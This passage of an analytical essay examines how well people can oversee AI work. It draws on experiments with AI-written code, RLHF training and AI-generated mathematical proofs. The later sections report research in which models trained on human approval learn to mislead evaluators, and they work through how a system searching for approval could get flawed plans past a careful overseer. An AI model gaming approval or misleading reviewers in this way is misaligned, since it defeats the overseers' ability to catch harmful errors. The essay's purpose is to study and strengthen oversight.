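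The essay's longest example is linear regression, fitting a straight line to data, which most scientists use and think they understand. It includes a puzzle published by the statistician Frederic Lord in 1967. Suppose that girls at a school weigh 50 kilograms on average and boys 60, both in autumn and the following summer, and that children who start above or below their group's average tend to end the year half as far from it. One statistician sees no change in either average and concludes that nothing happened. Another compares a girl and a boy who both weighed 55 kilograms in autumn. The girl started above the girls' average, so she will probably weigh about 52.5 in summer, and the boy, who started below the boys' average, about 57.5. The second statistician concludes that boys gain more weight than girls.

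Shiffrin and his co-authors side with the first statistician. They think the second has mistaken regression to the mean for a real difference, and they point out that the same reasoning gives the opposite result when applied backwards in time. A girl and a boy who both weigh 55 kilograms in summer probably weighed about 52.5 and 57.5 in autumn, so the boy lost weight. Kellen and Spektor (2026), in *Scientific Misunderstanding*, reply that the statisticians are answering different questions. The first compares the groups as they are, and the second compares children who start at the same weight. They also argue that a single coherent process could produce both results, including the reversal. Yu (2026), with Sigert Ariens and Niels Vanhasbroeck, also thinks the paradox disappears once the statisticians specify their questions.

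As with the calculus argument, disagreement among experts doesn't show that one side overrates its understanding. But the disagreement still matters to anyone who relies on them. A hospital that asked the two statisticians whether boys were gaining more weight would get opposite answers, even though each could be justified in feeling that he understood the data.

Several replies object that the essay uses "illusion" too broadly. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that every scientific explanation is incomplete, so incompleteness can't be what makes an explanation an illusion. He would keep the word for cases such as scientists who ignore contrary evidence or don't realise how limited their explanations are. Yu and his co-authors propose something similar, because "illusion" implies that people are unaware of what their understanding lacks. Motz, Magliano and colleagues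 (2026), in *What Understanding Is For*, would judge understanding by whether it is good enough for its purpose.

The critics seem right about the word, and their narrower definition suits oversight better. The engineer needs to know only enough about the old database to predict failures that could harm patients, and he has an illusion of understanding if he wrongly believes he knows that much. The essay gives good reasons to think that scientists make this mistake, but its examples can't show how often. Shiffrin and his co-authors themselves say it is difficult to tell whether scientists know when their understanding is an illusion.

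Heck proposes making explanations easier to prove wrong. Scientists can preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, so that they can't later forget or quietly revise what they expected. They can also write their theory as a formal model, whose equations make precise predictions. But a formal model can leave a faulty explanation undetected, as Newton's correct calculation did. Heck acknowledges that a model that fits the data may still be wrong, and recommends testing it under new conditions, such as loaded dice in Newton's case.

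Aircraft makers already work somewhat like this. Shiffrin and his co-authors note that the makers test their designs in wind tunnels rather than relying on the equations of fluid flow alone. An engineer who has misunderstood how air moves over a wing may discover the mistake in the tunnel, before anyone flies in the aircraft.

### When expert confidence deserves trust

Some experts judge their own accuracy very well. When American weather forecasters give a 30% chance of rain, it rains on roughly 30% of those days. They give numerical forecasts of the same kind of event every day and find out within a day or so whether it happened.

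Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions quickly, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting expert intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with fast and clear feedback, to learn those cues. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who hear much less about whether their diagnoses were right.

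Without those conditions, training may not help. *Uncertainty in experts' judgments exposes the vulnerability of research reporting anecdotes* describes experts who judged stories about clever animals no better than lay people did. The researchers attribute this to a lack of the minimal conditions for expertise. They add that a small group of experts who work closely together may come to share an opinion without noticing, and see a familiar pattern in random noise. So if three engineers from the same department all approve the migration, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

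Peer review also meets the conditions poorly. Reviewers seldom learn which errors they missed, and a flawed paper may go unchallenged for years. This could partly explain why experienced reviewers found so few of the planted errors, although neither experiment tested it.

The engineer's experience gives him good feedback on some steps and almost none on others. If the copying program drops records, he sees a wrong count within minutes. If the switch-over fails, the wards telephone on Monday morning. But a lost allergy code goes unnoticed until a doctor prescribes the drug to that patient, perhaps a year later. Even then, the hospital may record a new allergy without tracing it to the migration. After ten migrations he could be an excellent judge of whether the weekend will go smoothly and still have learned nothing about his ability to spot a bad conversion. He might also feel sure of the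 conversion because the other steps have always gone well.

He also sees results only for the plans he approves. If he rejects a sound plan, the hospital never runs it, so he doesn't find out that he was wrong. *Don't forget the world outside the lab* (Bachmann, van Maanen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers who overestimate how far their laboratory results apply can discover this by working on practical problems. The engineer already works on practical problems, but that helps only if somebody checks the results.

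In principle, an AI system that knows more than the engineer does could give him better feedback than he has ever had. If it planned hundreds of routine migrations for different hospitals, and someone recorded his predictions and what went wrong, he could become as well calibrated about routine migrations as a forecaster is about rain. The same would apply to programmers who review AI-written code, if someone told them about the bugs they let through. The engineer would have to be careful after each new version of the system, because it might make different mistakes.

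A novel plan gives an expert no earlier cases from which to learn how such plans fail. Suppose an AI system proposes replacing a hospital's database with a design that no engineer has used before. The cues that the reviewing engineer has learned from other plans may mislead him. With human colleagues, a missing section or a careless diagram often means that the author hasn't thought the problem through, but a capable system can write a complete and tidy document whether or not the design is sound. And if the worst failures would appear only years later, the engineer can't wait for feedback before deciding.

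Scientists often manage with shallow understanding because someone else understands the rest. Keil (2012), in *Feasibility of Folk Science*, attributes much of the success of science to how scientists draw on and defer to other people's understanding. The engineer does this when he asks a pharmacist which allergy codes matter most. He can still do it for the familiar parts of the new plan, and can perhaps test other parts on copies of the records. But if nobody has worked with a part, he can ask only the system that wrote the plan. He may still notice flaws in those parts that the administrator would miss, but neither he nor the hospital has any record showing how far to trust his feeling that he has found them all.

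## What happens to this judgement when an AI did the work?

The mathematicians and journal reviewers were checking other people's work. Programmers now often review code that an AI wrote, which is closer to the administrator's job. Like a migration plan, code can read well and pass its checks but still contain a serious flaw. Code also suits experiments, because researchers can plant a flaw in a program and compare people's confidence that it works with whether they found the flaw.

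### Flaws that the checks miss

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people who knew some Python each did six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits code by itself when asked. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before they could hand in a solution, it had to pass a set of automatic checks, which the researchers had told them covered only basic functionality.

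The researchers decided in advance whether the agent's first attempt would contain a flaw. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it contained an error that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, a flaw that the available checks miss and only inspection, reasoning or a targeted test can find. The lost allergy codes are also a silent defect, because the hospital's check counts the records and the count is correct.

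One result went missing, leaving 71 tasks with a silent defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 and handed in the other 43 with it still there. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. When the two halves of the session are combined, their confidence averages about 4.05 for the faulty solutions and 4.25 for the repaired ones, so a manager who saw only the ratings could hardly have told which solutions were faulty.

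The time people took was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so this difference alone doesn't show that catching a flaw takes longer. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because its participants had nothing to repair. It showed 86 programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what a correct result must look like, and asked only whether each assertion was correct. Those who recognised an incorrect assertion still took longer than those who accepted it (123 seconds compared with 97).

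They also did badly, correctly identifying 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. One incorrect assertion failed only if an item that both lists shared appeared twice in the first list, and just 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. To reject an assertion like this, a programmer has to think of an unusual input, much as the administrator would have to think of a doctor who typed "pen. gives rash".

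Dissanayake and colleagues also asked participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and the ratings were somewhat informative. They averaged 4.14 out of 5 when people caught the silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. People used the scale differently, so ratings were hard to compare between people but more informative when compared across one person's tasks. The 16 participants who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the task where they caught it. However, participants gave the ratings after finishing, when those who had found a bug had good reason to think they had looked carefully. The rating might be less useful from an administrator who has found nothing.

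### Where the checking went wrong

Nearly all the participants did some checking of their own. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far it got in each of the 71 tasks.

| How far the checking got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Participant produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
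| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which makes 28.)

The biggest loss came between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In one task, adding up members' charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. For the migration, the equivalent test is to convert one oddly worded allergy and see where it ends up, which the administrator could not learn from rerunning the record count.

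Five times, participants had evidence of the defect on the screen and did not realise what it meant. They had chosen a good test, but they also needed to know what the right result would look like. The administrator might see "pen. gives rash" in the notes field and think the entry had arrived safely.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they chose better tests and read the results better. Their average confidence on these tasks barely moved, from 4.17 to 4.09, so the gap between confidence and performance narrowed only because performance improved. Every participant received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Suspicion may also explain some of it, since one participant said that failing a task had made them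 suspect a trap in the questions.

Seeing the agent fail may sharpen people's attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it fits older research on automation showing that people monitor a machine less closely the longer it works well. Researchers call this complacency. Hospital staff whose AI system has planned nine good migrations will probably read the tenth plan less carefully than the first.

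The overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 9 of 12 in the easiest task and 1 of 12 in the hardest, so 39% is not a reliable estimate of how often programmers catch AI errors. The tasks were also short and had no consequences for the participants, one of whom admitted to making less effort for that reason.

It is unclear how much skill helps. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experience made people more accurate. The finding about confidence is better supported than any of these percentages, because it appeared in both experiments, which used different tasks and different people.

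### Checking AI work on the job

Professionals have more to lose, but they also have more to read. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. They describe four shortcuts that these developers use when reviewing finished work:

- reading the agent's plan and assuming that the agent followed it
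- treating code that passes its tests as correct
- skimming the code and the agent's summary for anything odd
- trusting the agent on subjects they don't know themselves

The shortcut with the plan matters most for the administrator, because she sees only the plan. Even if she understands it perfectly, her approval protects patients only if the system does what the plan describes. People who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects check its work least on the subjects they know least about. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit".

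Some developers gave two different agents the same task and felt safer when the answers agreed. This is reasonable up to a point, but two systems trained on similar data may make the same mistake, as three engineers from one department may.

Trusting the tests and skimming the code lets silent defects through. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary because no developer can follow everything an agent does, and developers surely do need shortcuts of some kind. The interviews can't show how often defects get through this way, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers also tended to give their agents small tasks, which are easier to review than long ones.

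Not all of them misjudged how much they understood. One said their understanding of agent-written code was "very surface level" because they had not written it. Another read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that person's exact knowledge of how the code worked when making decisions.

### Finishing the work without understanding it

People judge their grasp of procedures fairly well, probably because they notice when they can't carry one out. Programmers used to get similar feedback from their own work. Diomidis Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code without help must first understand it, or the change won't work. If an AI makes the change, it can pass the tests even when the programmer doesn't understand the code, so the programmer can go on believing that they do.

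Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured what people learn in this situation. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Then everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

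The group with the assistant scored lower, averaging 50% against 67% for the group without it, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. (The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be 15 percentage points, not 17.) The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions to it. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill an overseer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned this skill by running into more errors and having to fix them.

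How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four participants had it write all the code and finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and they scored 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86%. Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions might have done well anyway.

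Other research is consistent with this. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was no longer available. This could be partly because weaker solvers ask for more help. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI help can improve immediate performance while later performance without it stays the same or falls. The result varies a lot with the design of the interaction. This gives the administrator a reason to ask the system what happens to an allergy it can't match, and to work out the consequences herself, before asking it for a summary of the plan.

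In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the group that used AI learned less and apparently knew it, since the group without AI reported having learned more. So using an AI does not always inflate people's opinion of their own understanding. But participants reported how much they had learned after a quiz that had just shown them what they didn't know, and the administrator signs without taking one. The result might therefore be better evidence for testing people than for their ability to judge themselves unaided. It also compares group averages, which can't show whether each person knew which parts of Trio they had understood.

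### Borrowed knowledge

An AI system can also make people feel more knowledgeable just by being available to ask, much as scientists' knowledge did in Sloman and Rabb's experiment. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil (2015) found a similar effect with internet searches. People who had just looked up answers online rated themselves better able to answer questions on unrelated subjects than people who had not searched. Those answers could not have helped with the new questions, so the people who had searched seem to have counted what they could look up as part of what they knew.

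An AI assistant should have at least as strong an effect, since it immediately answers the exact question someone asks. This is an inference, because neither experiment involved a language model. If it is right, the administrator would feel more confident about the conversion after an hour of asking about the weekend rota, even if allergies never came up.

Someone with a good assistant can solve problems they could not solve alone, and a hospital may not care whether the knowledge is in the administrator's head or on her screen. But it matters here because she is supposed to be checking the same system that answers her questions. If the system has overlooked the unmatched allergies, its answers may overlook them too. She also has to know that there is something to ask about.

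### Explanations that seem clear

C. Thi Nguyen argued in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that people use a feeling of clarity to decide when they have thought about something enough. Keil and Ylikoski describe the same stopping signal, but Nguyen's concern is that someone can produce the feeling on purpose. An explanation designed to feel clear can lead people to stop inquiring early, whether or not it is any good. This can also happen without anyone intending it, because language models write fluently even when they are wrong.

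Experiments on explanations of AI systems suggest that people's feeling of understanding is a poor guide to how well they understand these systems too. Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) showed people without technical training how much each factor had contributed to an AI model's individual predictions. These people felt that they understood the model, but rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested it. Judith Sieker and colleagues (2024) studied a system that answered questions about pictures. The researchers sometimes gave the system only black-and-white versions, so that it could not detect colours, and asked whether explanations helped people notice this limitation. The explanations did not help, and generally made the system seem more competent regardless of how well it was doing.

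Kaufman and colleagues come closest to the administrator's case, because they varied the quality of the explanation. Each assertion came with an accurate comment in plain English, a comment that was wrong or too strict, a comment that left out a condition, or no comment. The researchers had predicted that comments would help people judge the assertions, but they found no overall benefit, even from accurate comments. People spent about 20 seconds longer when they had an accurate comment.

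People did worst with comments that left something out. They judged 54% of the assertions correctly, compared with 63% when there was no comment, yet they were more confident, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99. The drop in accuracy was statistically reliable only when compared with accurate comments, and the rise in confidence only when compared with no comment. Both effects are modest, and older models wrote most of the comments. Still, the administrator is likely to get an incomplete explanation. A description of the conversion that never mentions the notes field could contain nothing false, and it would be easier to follow than a complete one. She might have been more careful if the proposal had not explained the conversion at all.

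Explanations may still be useful to an overseer. The programmers in this experiment got one fixed comment and couldn't ask about it, whereas Shen and Tamkin's best scorers asked questions themselves. Other kinds of help, such as having a second AI criticise the first one's work, may work better than a comment.

### Training on human approval

A system's training may also make its mistakes harder to see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people rate a model's answers. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict these ratings, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, the language model can improve its score by making its answers look right.

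Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. The evaluators approved more of the models' work after the training, although it was correct hardly any more often.

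The evaluators also made more false approvals, meaning they approved work they would have rejected if they had seen its flaw. Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the story questions, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41% to 65% with one and from 47% to 70% with the other. For programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%, even though evaluators spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators thought of.

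These results now need a large qualification. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll ran the original code and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that in about 87% of cases the language model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model had not seen the stories at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. When the three researchers gave both models the full stories, replaced the language model with a newer one and made some other changes, training raised the language model's accuracy from 49% to 72%.

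They did this for only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. But their work makes it doubtful that ordinary training has effects as large as those Wen and colleagues reported. The evaluators in the original study did approve more wrong answers, so the study still shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. It is much weaker evidence that this happens when the people or programs giving the ratings can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Wen and colleagues' own results are consistent with this, since a model they trained on actual correctness misled evaluators far less often.

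The flaw in the experiment resembles what happens when a system becomes more capable than the people who rate it. A reward model without access to the story is in much the same position as an administrator who has never seen the database. Suppose a company trained a planning system on whether hospital administrators approved its plans. They would tend to approve plans that read smoothly, and few would ask about unmatched allergies. Unlike the model with the shortened stories, a capable system could work out a good plan, and that plan would often be the one administrators liked. But where a sound plan needs an awkward paragraph about allergies that end up in a notes field, the training would favour leaving that paragraph out.

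## What can a less capable overseer check, and how much is the approval worth?

A system that learns to write proposals that read smoothly is a problem mainly for an overseer who relies on the writing. The administrator could also check the plan itself, even though she could never have drawn it up. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how much such checking can achieve.

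### Is checking easier than producing?

Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but anyone can check a finished one in a minute. Wei adds in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while a user can quickly tell whether the site works. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that most work people delegate is easier to check than to do. An overseer can refuse whatever she can't follow and ask for something clearer. If she can't tell whether a program will ever stop running, she can send it back and ask for one that obviously will.

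Christiano also points out that a flaw is much easier to confirm than to find. It is hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but if someone says where the hole is, a competent reader can usually check. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, makes the same argument in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. The administrator would never have thought of "pen. gives rash", but if the engineer tells her that this entry will end up in the notes field, she can convert it and see whether it does. The experiment with planted defects gives this some support, since participants who had evidence of a silent defect in front of them usually recognised it.

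John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, thinks the intuition comes from a special class of problems, called NP, in which a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution. Sudoku is one example. The claim that some allergy gets lost is similar, because a single lost allergy proves it. But an overseer who approves a plan needs to know that no allergy gets lost. That is a claim about every entry in the database, and no single example can prove it. If the plan's author wants to deceive her, her position is worse still, because she has to find every gap and the author needs only one.

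Wentworth also distrusts the evidence from everyday products. A buyer knows at once whether a keyboard types, but her wrists may not start to hurt for years, and even then she may not blame the keyboard. People rarely notice when their checking has failed, so they remember it as more reliable than it was. Defenders of Christiano's view reply that hidden flaws in keyboards don't matter to this argument unless designing a better keyboard would be easier than finding the flaws. That seems right as a defence of the claim that checking is easier than producing. But checking can be easier than producing and still not be good enough to protect patients, which is what the hospital needs.

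Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to end in disaster, accepts the use of computers to check an AI's mathematical proofs. In a 2021 debate with Ngo, he said he would be extremely interested in an AI that only proved theorems, without having to explain them to people, if some theorem could save the world. But he denied that helping people make AI safe resembles proving a theorem. Elsewhere he compares a far more capable system's plan to an air conditioner design shown to someone in the Middle Ages, who could study every part and still not see why cold air would come out, because they don't know the physics it relies on.

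That person could refuse the air conditioner, as Christiano would advise, and lose only some comfort, but people who refuse a plan sometimes lose much more. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and may take only actions the ants would recognise. When a fungus strikes, the humans can lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. So Christiano's advice works well where a plan that people can check does nearly as much good as the best plan, which is probably true of moving patient records but may not be true of finding a cure for a disease.

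### What there is to check

The parts of a single plan can differ a lot in how an overseer can check them.

| What the overseer can check | Example from the migration | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The result, afterwards | On Monday, the wards can open their patients' records | Harm that appears after the old database has gone |
| Each step | The engineer converts some entries and compares them with the originals | A rare entry that he didn't try |
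| A formal proof | A computer confirms that every typed allergy becomes either a code or an item on a pharmacist's list | Anything that the proven statement leaves out |
| Only the author's word | The system reports that its list covers how this hospital's doctors write | The report is wrong |

Checking steps by sampling works poorly for rare flaws. Suppose the conversion loses one allergy in a thousand. If the engineer compares 100 random entries with the originals, he has about a 10% chance of finding a lost one. For a 95% chance, he would have to compare about 3,000.

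A small change to the plan would help more. The conversion program could print every entry it couldn't match, and someone at the hospital could read the printout instead of relying on the system's claim that the list of phrasings is complete. The administrator doesn't need to understand databases to ask for this, but she does need to know that the conversion can fail to find a match.

### Verified but not understood

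Of these checks, a formal proof offers the most certainty, and mathematicians have recently had to work out what to do with a great many formal proofs. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of results from an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of related results. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Anyone can run the check, so nobody has to trust the model or the company about whether the steps follow.

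People can therefore know that a theorem is true without understanding why. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* calls the new AI-written papers "almost impenetrable to human minds". According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee reported that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. With a Lean proof, he could still cite the result and build on it, but he couldn't say what would happen if one of its assumptions were slightly weaker, which is part of understanding it. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), an outside advisory group that OpenAI consulted described the release as the start of a process, because people still need time to understand the work.

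According to Infobae, only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the first withdrawals to a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean rejects. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

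Reports conflict on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the manuscripts without Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts, about 2% of the collection, but that isn't an error rate because hardly anyone can have read the rest closely yet.

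### Does the proof say what people meant?

Lean establishes that a formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms behind it. People still have to check that the statement means what they intended, and that any explanation in ordinary language matches the proof Lean accepted.

A small example shows the second problem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a false proof of it. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 that product is −1 and the original expression is 1. When they asked for the proof in Lean, the chatbot used the right factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted "the proof" would have trusted a false argument.

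The same paper reports mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth fluid motion can break down, and published both a written proof and a Lean version. At one point, the written proof limits the size of a function's derivatives by using four extra derivatives of another function. The Lean version needs five, so it proves a weaker result at that step, and it does so by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, a mathematician who reads the written proof to learn why fluid motion can break down is studying an argument that no computer has checked.

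The administrator would have the same problem if the AI system proved that its conversion program was safe. The proof would be about the program, but she would be reading the proposal, which could still say that all allergies arrive as codes.

Other mathematicians dispute whether a formal statement answers the original question. In October OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Such a proof is part of another famous prize problem. Peter Woit, a frequent critic of hype in physics, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence. Under the official description of the problem, this form counts only if the proof also establishes further properties. If Woit is right, OpenAI's announcement oversold a proof that the computer had checked correctly. Assessing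 his objection takes specialist knowledge, but a specialist can compare the Lean statement with the official description instead of working through OpenAI's 1,147-page written proof.

This saves a lot of reading. OpenAI had released ten other results in August in a 249-page document. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) reports that a reader had to compare only twelve statements to check that the formal versions meant the right thing. The reader would also need to check the definitions those statements use, since a theorem about "allergies" means little if its formal definition of an allergy includes only entries that already have a code.

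Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every possible case. This rules out a general translator that people could trust without checking its output, but it doesn't prevent an expert from checking a particular statement. Similarly, programmers can write programs that obviously stop, even though no general test can determine whether every program stops.

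For the hospital, choosing what to prove may be harder than obtaining the proof. Mathematicians stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely long before any AI solved it, but nobody has stated precisely what should happen to this hospital's allergy records. Suppose the system proves that every record in the old database has exactly one counterpart in the new one. A patient's penicillin allergy could still fail to trigger a warning. A better statement is that every typed allergy either becomes a code that triggers the right warning or goes to a pharmacist before the switch-over. The administrator can help choose this statement, because she can insist that the drug warnings keep working without knowing how to prove that they will. Even then, no proof can establish which drug a doctor meant by an ambiguous note.

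### Approving what one can't check

For much of the plan, the administrator has little more than the system's word. Patients are often in this position when a doctor proposes a treatment. Steven Joffe and colleagues (2001) surveyed 207 people with cancer who had recently joined clinical trials. Of these, 90% were satisfied with how they had given their consent, and most considered themselves well informed. But 74% did not recognise that their treatment was non-standard, 70% that it was unproven, and 63% that taking part could add to their risk. Hope or the wording of the questions may explain some of these answers, but the patients' satisfaction was still poor evidence that they knew what they had agreed to.

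Medicine can tolerate this partly because it doesn't depend on patients to find errors in a treatment. An ethics committee reviews a trial before any patient sees the consent form. Consent lets the patient decide whether the likely benefits are worth the risks to her, which she knows more about than her doctor does. The administrator's signature could work similarly if somebody else had checked the conversion. She would be deciding whether the hospital can manage a weekend of paper records, and her signature wouldn't imply that she had checked the code.

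If two systems, or a system and an engineer, gave her conflicting advice, she would face what the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls the novice/two-expert problem. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he asks how someone who can't assess the evidence can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He discusses five things that she could go by:

- how well each expert argues and answers the other's objections
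- how many other experts agree with each one
- what qualified people think of each expert's competence, including formal credentials
- whether either expert has interests or biases that could affect their advice
- how often each has been right before

The first is the least useful against a fluent AI system. Goldman allows that a novice can learn something from seeing one expert answer every objection while the other struggles, but he recognises that this may only show who debates better. He also warns against simply counting how many people agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, the agreement of a thousand of them adds nothing to his own testimony. Agreement among ten copies of one AI model similarly adds little, since they would probably overlook the same allergies.

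A track record is harder to fake. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but she can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. If the astronomer keeps being right, the novice has good reason to trust calculations she will never understand. The administrator could ask how the system's earlier migrations turned out. But that record, like the engineer's own experience, would be better evidence about the weekend switch-over than about lost allergy records.

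### The arithmetic of approval

Since the administrator can't check everything, some flawed plans will get past her. Suppose she reviews 100 plans, 10 of them flawed, and approves 95% of the sound ones and 61% of the flawed ones. The 61% is how often programmers handed in code with a silent defect. All three rates are assumptions, and a real hospital's could be quite different.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
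|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans | 6.1 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Sound plans | 85.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
| **All plans** | **91.6** | **8.4** | **100** |

Of the 91.6 plans she approves, 6.1 are flawed, or 6.7%, compared with 10% before her review. A plan she approves is therefore somewhat less likely to be flawed, but the quality of the system's plans matters much more. About 39% of the plans she approved would be flawed if half had been flawed to begin with, and about 0.6% if only one in a hundred had been.

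She also rejects slightly more sound plans than flawed ones. That is reasonable if a flawed plan can kill someone and a rejected plan means only a delay. Her review could still make patients less safe if it led the hospital to drop a better check. Suppose a trial run would reveal half of the flawed plans and never reject a sound one. Used alone, it would leave 5 flawed plans among 95, or 5.3%, which is a lower share than among the plans she approves.

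A second reviewer with the same rates would lower the 6.7% to 4.4% if the two made their mistakes independently. If both trusted the same explanation and missed the same flaws, the figure would stay at 6.7%.

### When the system searches for approval

The arithmetic so far assumes that the flawed plans were not chosen for their ability to get past her. Now suppose that she is far more careful, and any given flawed plan has only a 2% chance of convincing her. The system generates many flawed candidates and looks for one that she would approve. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n candidates would convince her is

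1 − 0.98ⁿ

This is 18% for 10 candidates, 51% for 35 and 87% for 100. She wouldn't need to read a hundred plans for this to happen. If the system could predict her reactions well enough, it could show her only one plan, chosen because it would convince her. She could still truthfully say that flawed plans almost never convince her.

The probability that she ends up with a flawed plan differs from the 87%, because the system might also come across a sound one. Suppose it generates candidates at random and submits the first one she would approve, and she would approve 95% of sound plans. The plan she gets is then flawed only about 0.2% of the time if nine in ten candidates are sound, but about 95% of the time if one in a thousand is. She is equally likely to get a flawed plan or a sound one when about one candidate in fifty is sound. Searching for approval is therefore most dangerous on hard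 problems, where sound plans are rarer than convincing flawed ones. It is also dangerous if the system ranks all its candidates by how likely she is to approve them, since a convincing flawed plan may then outrank a sound one.

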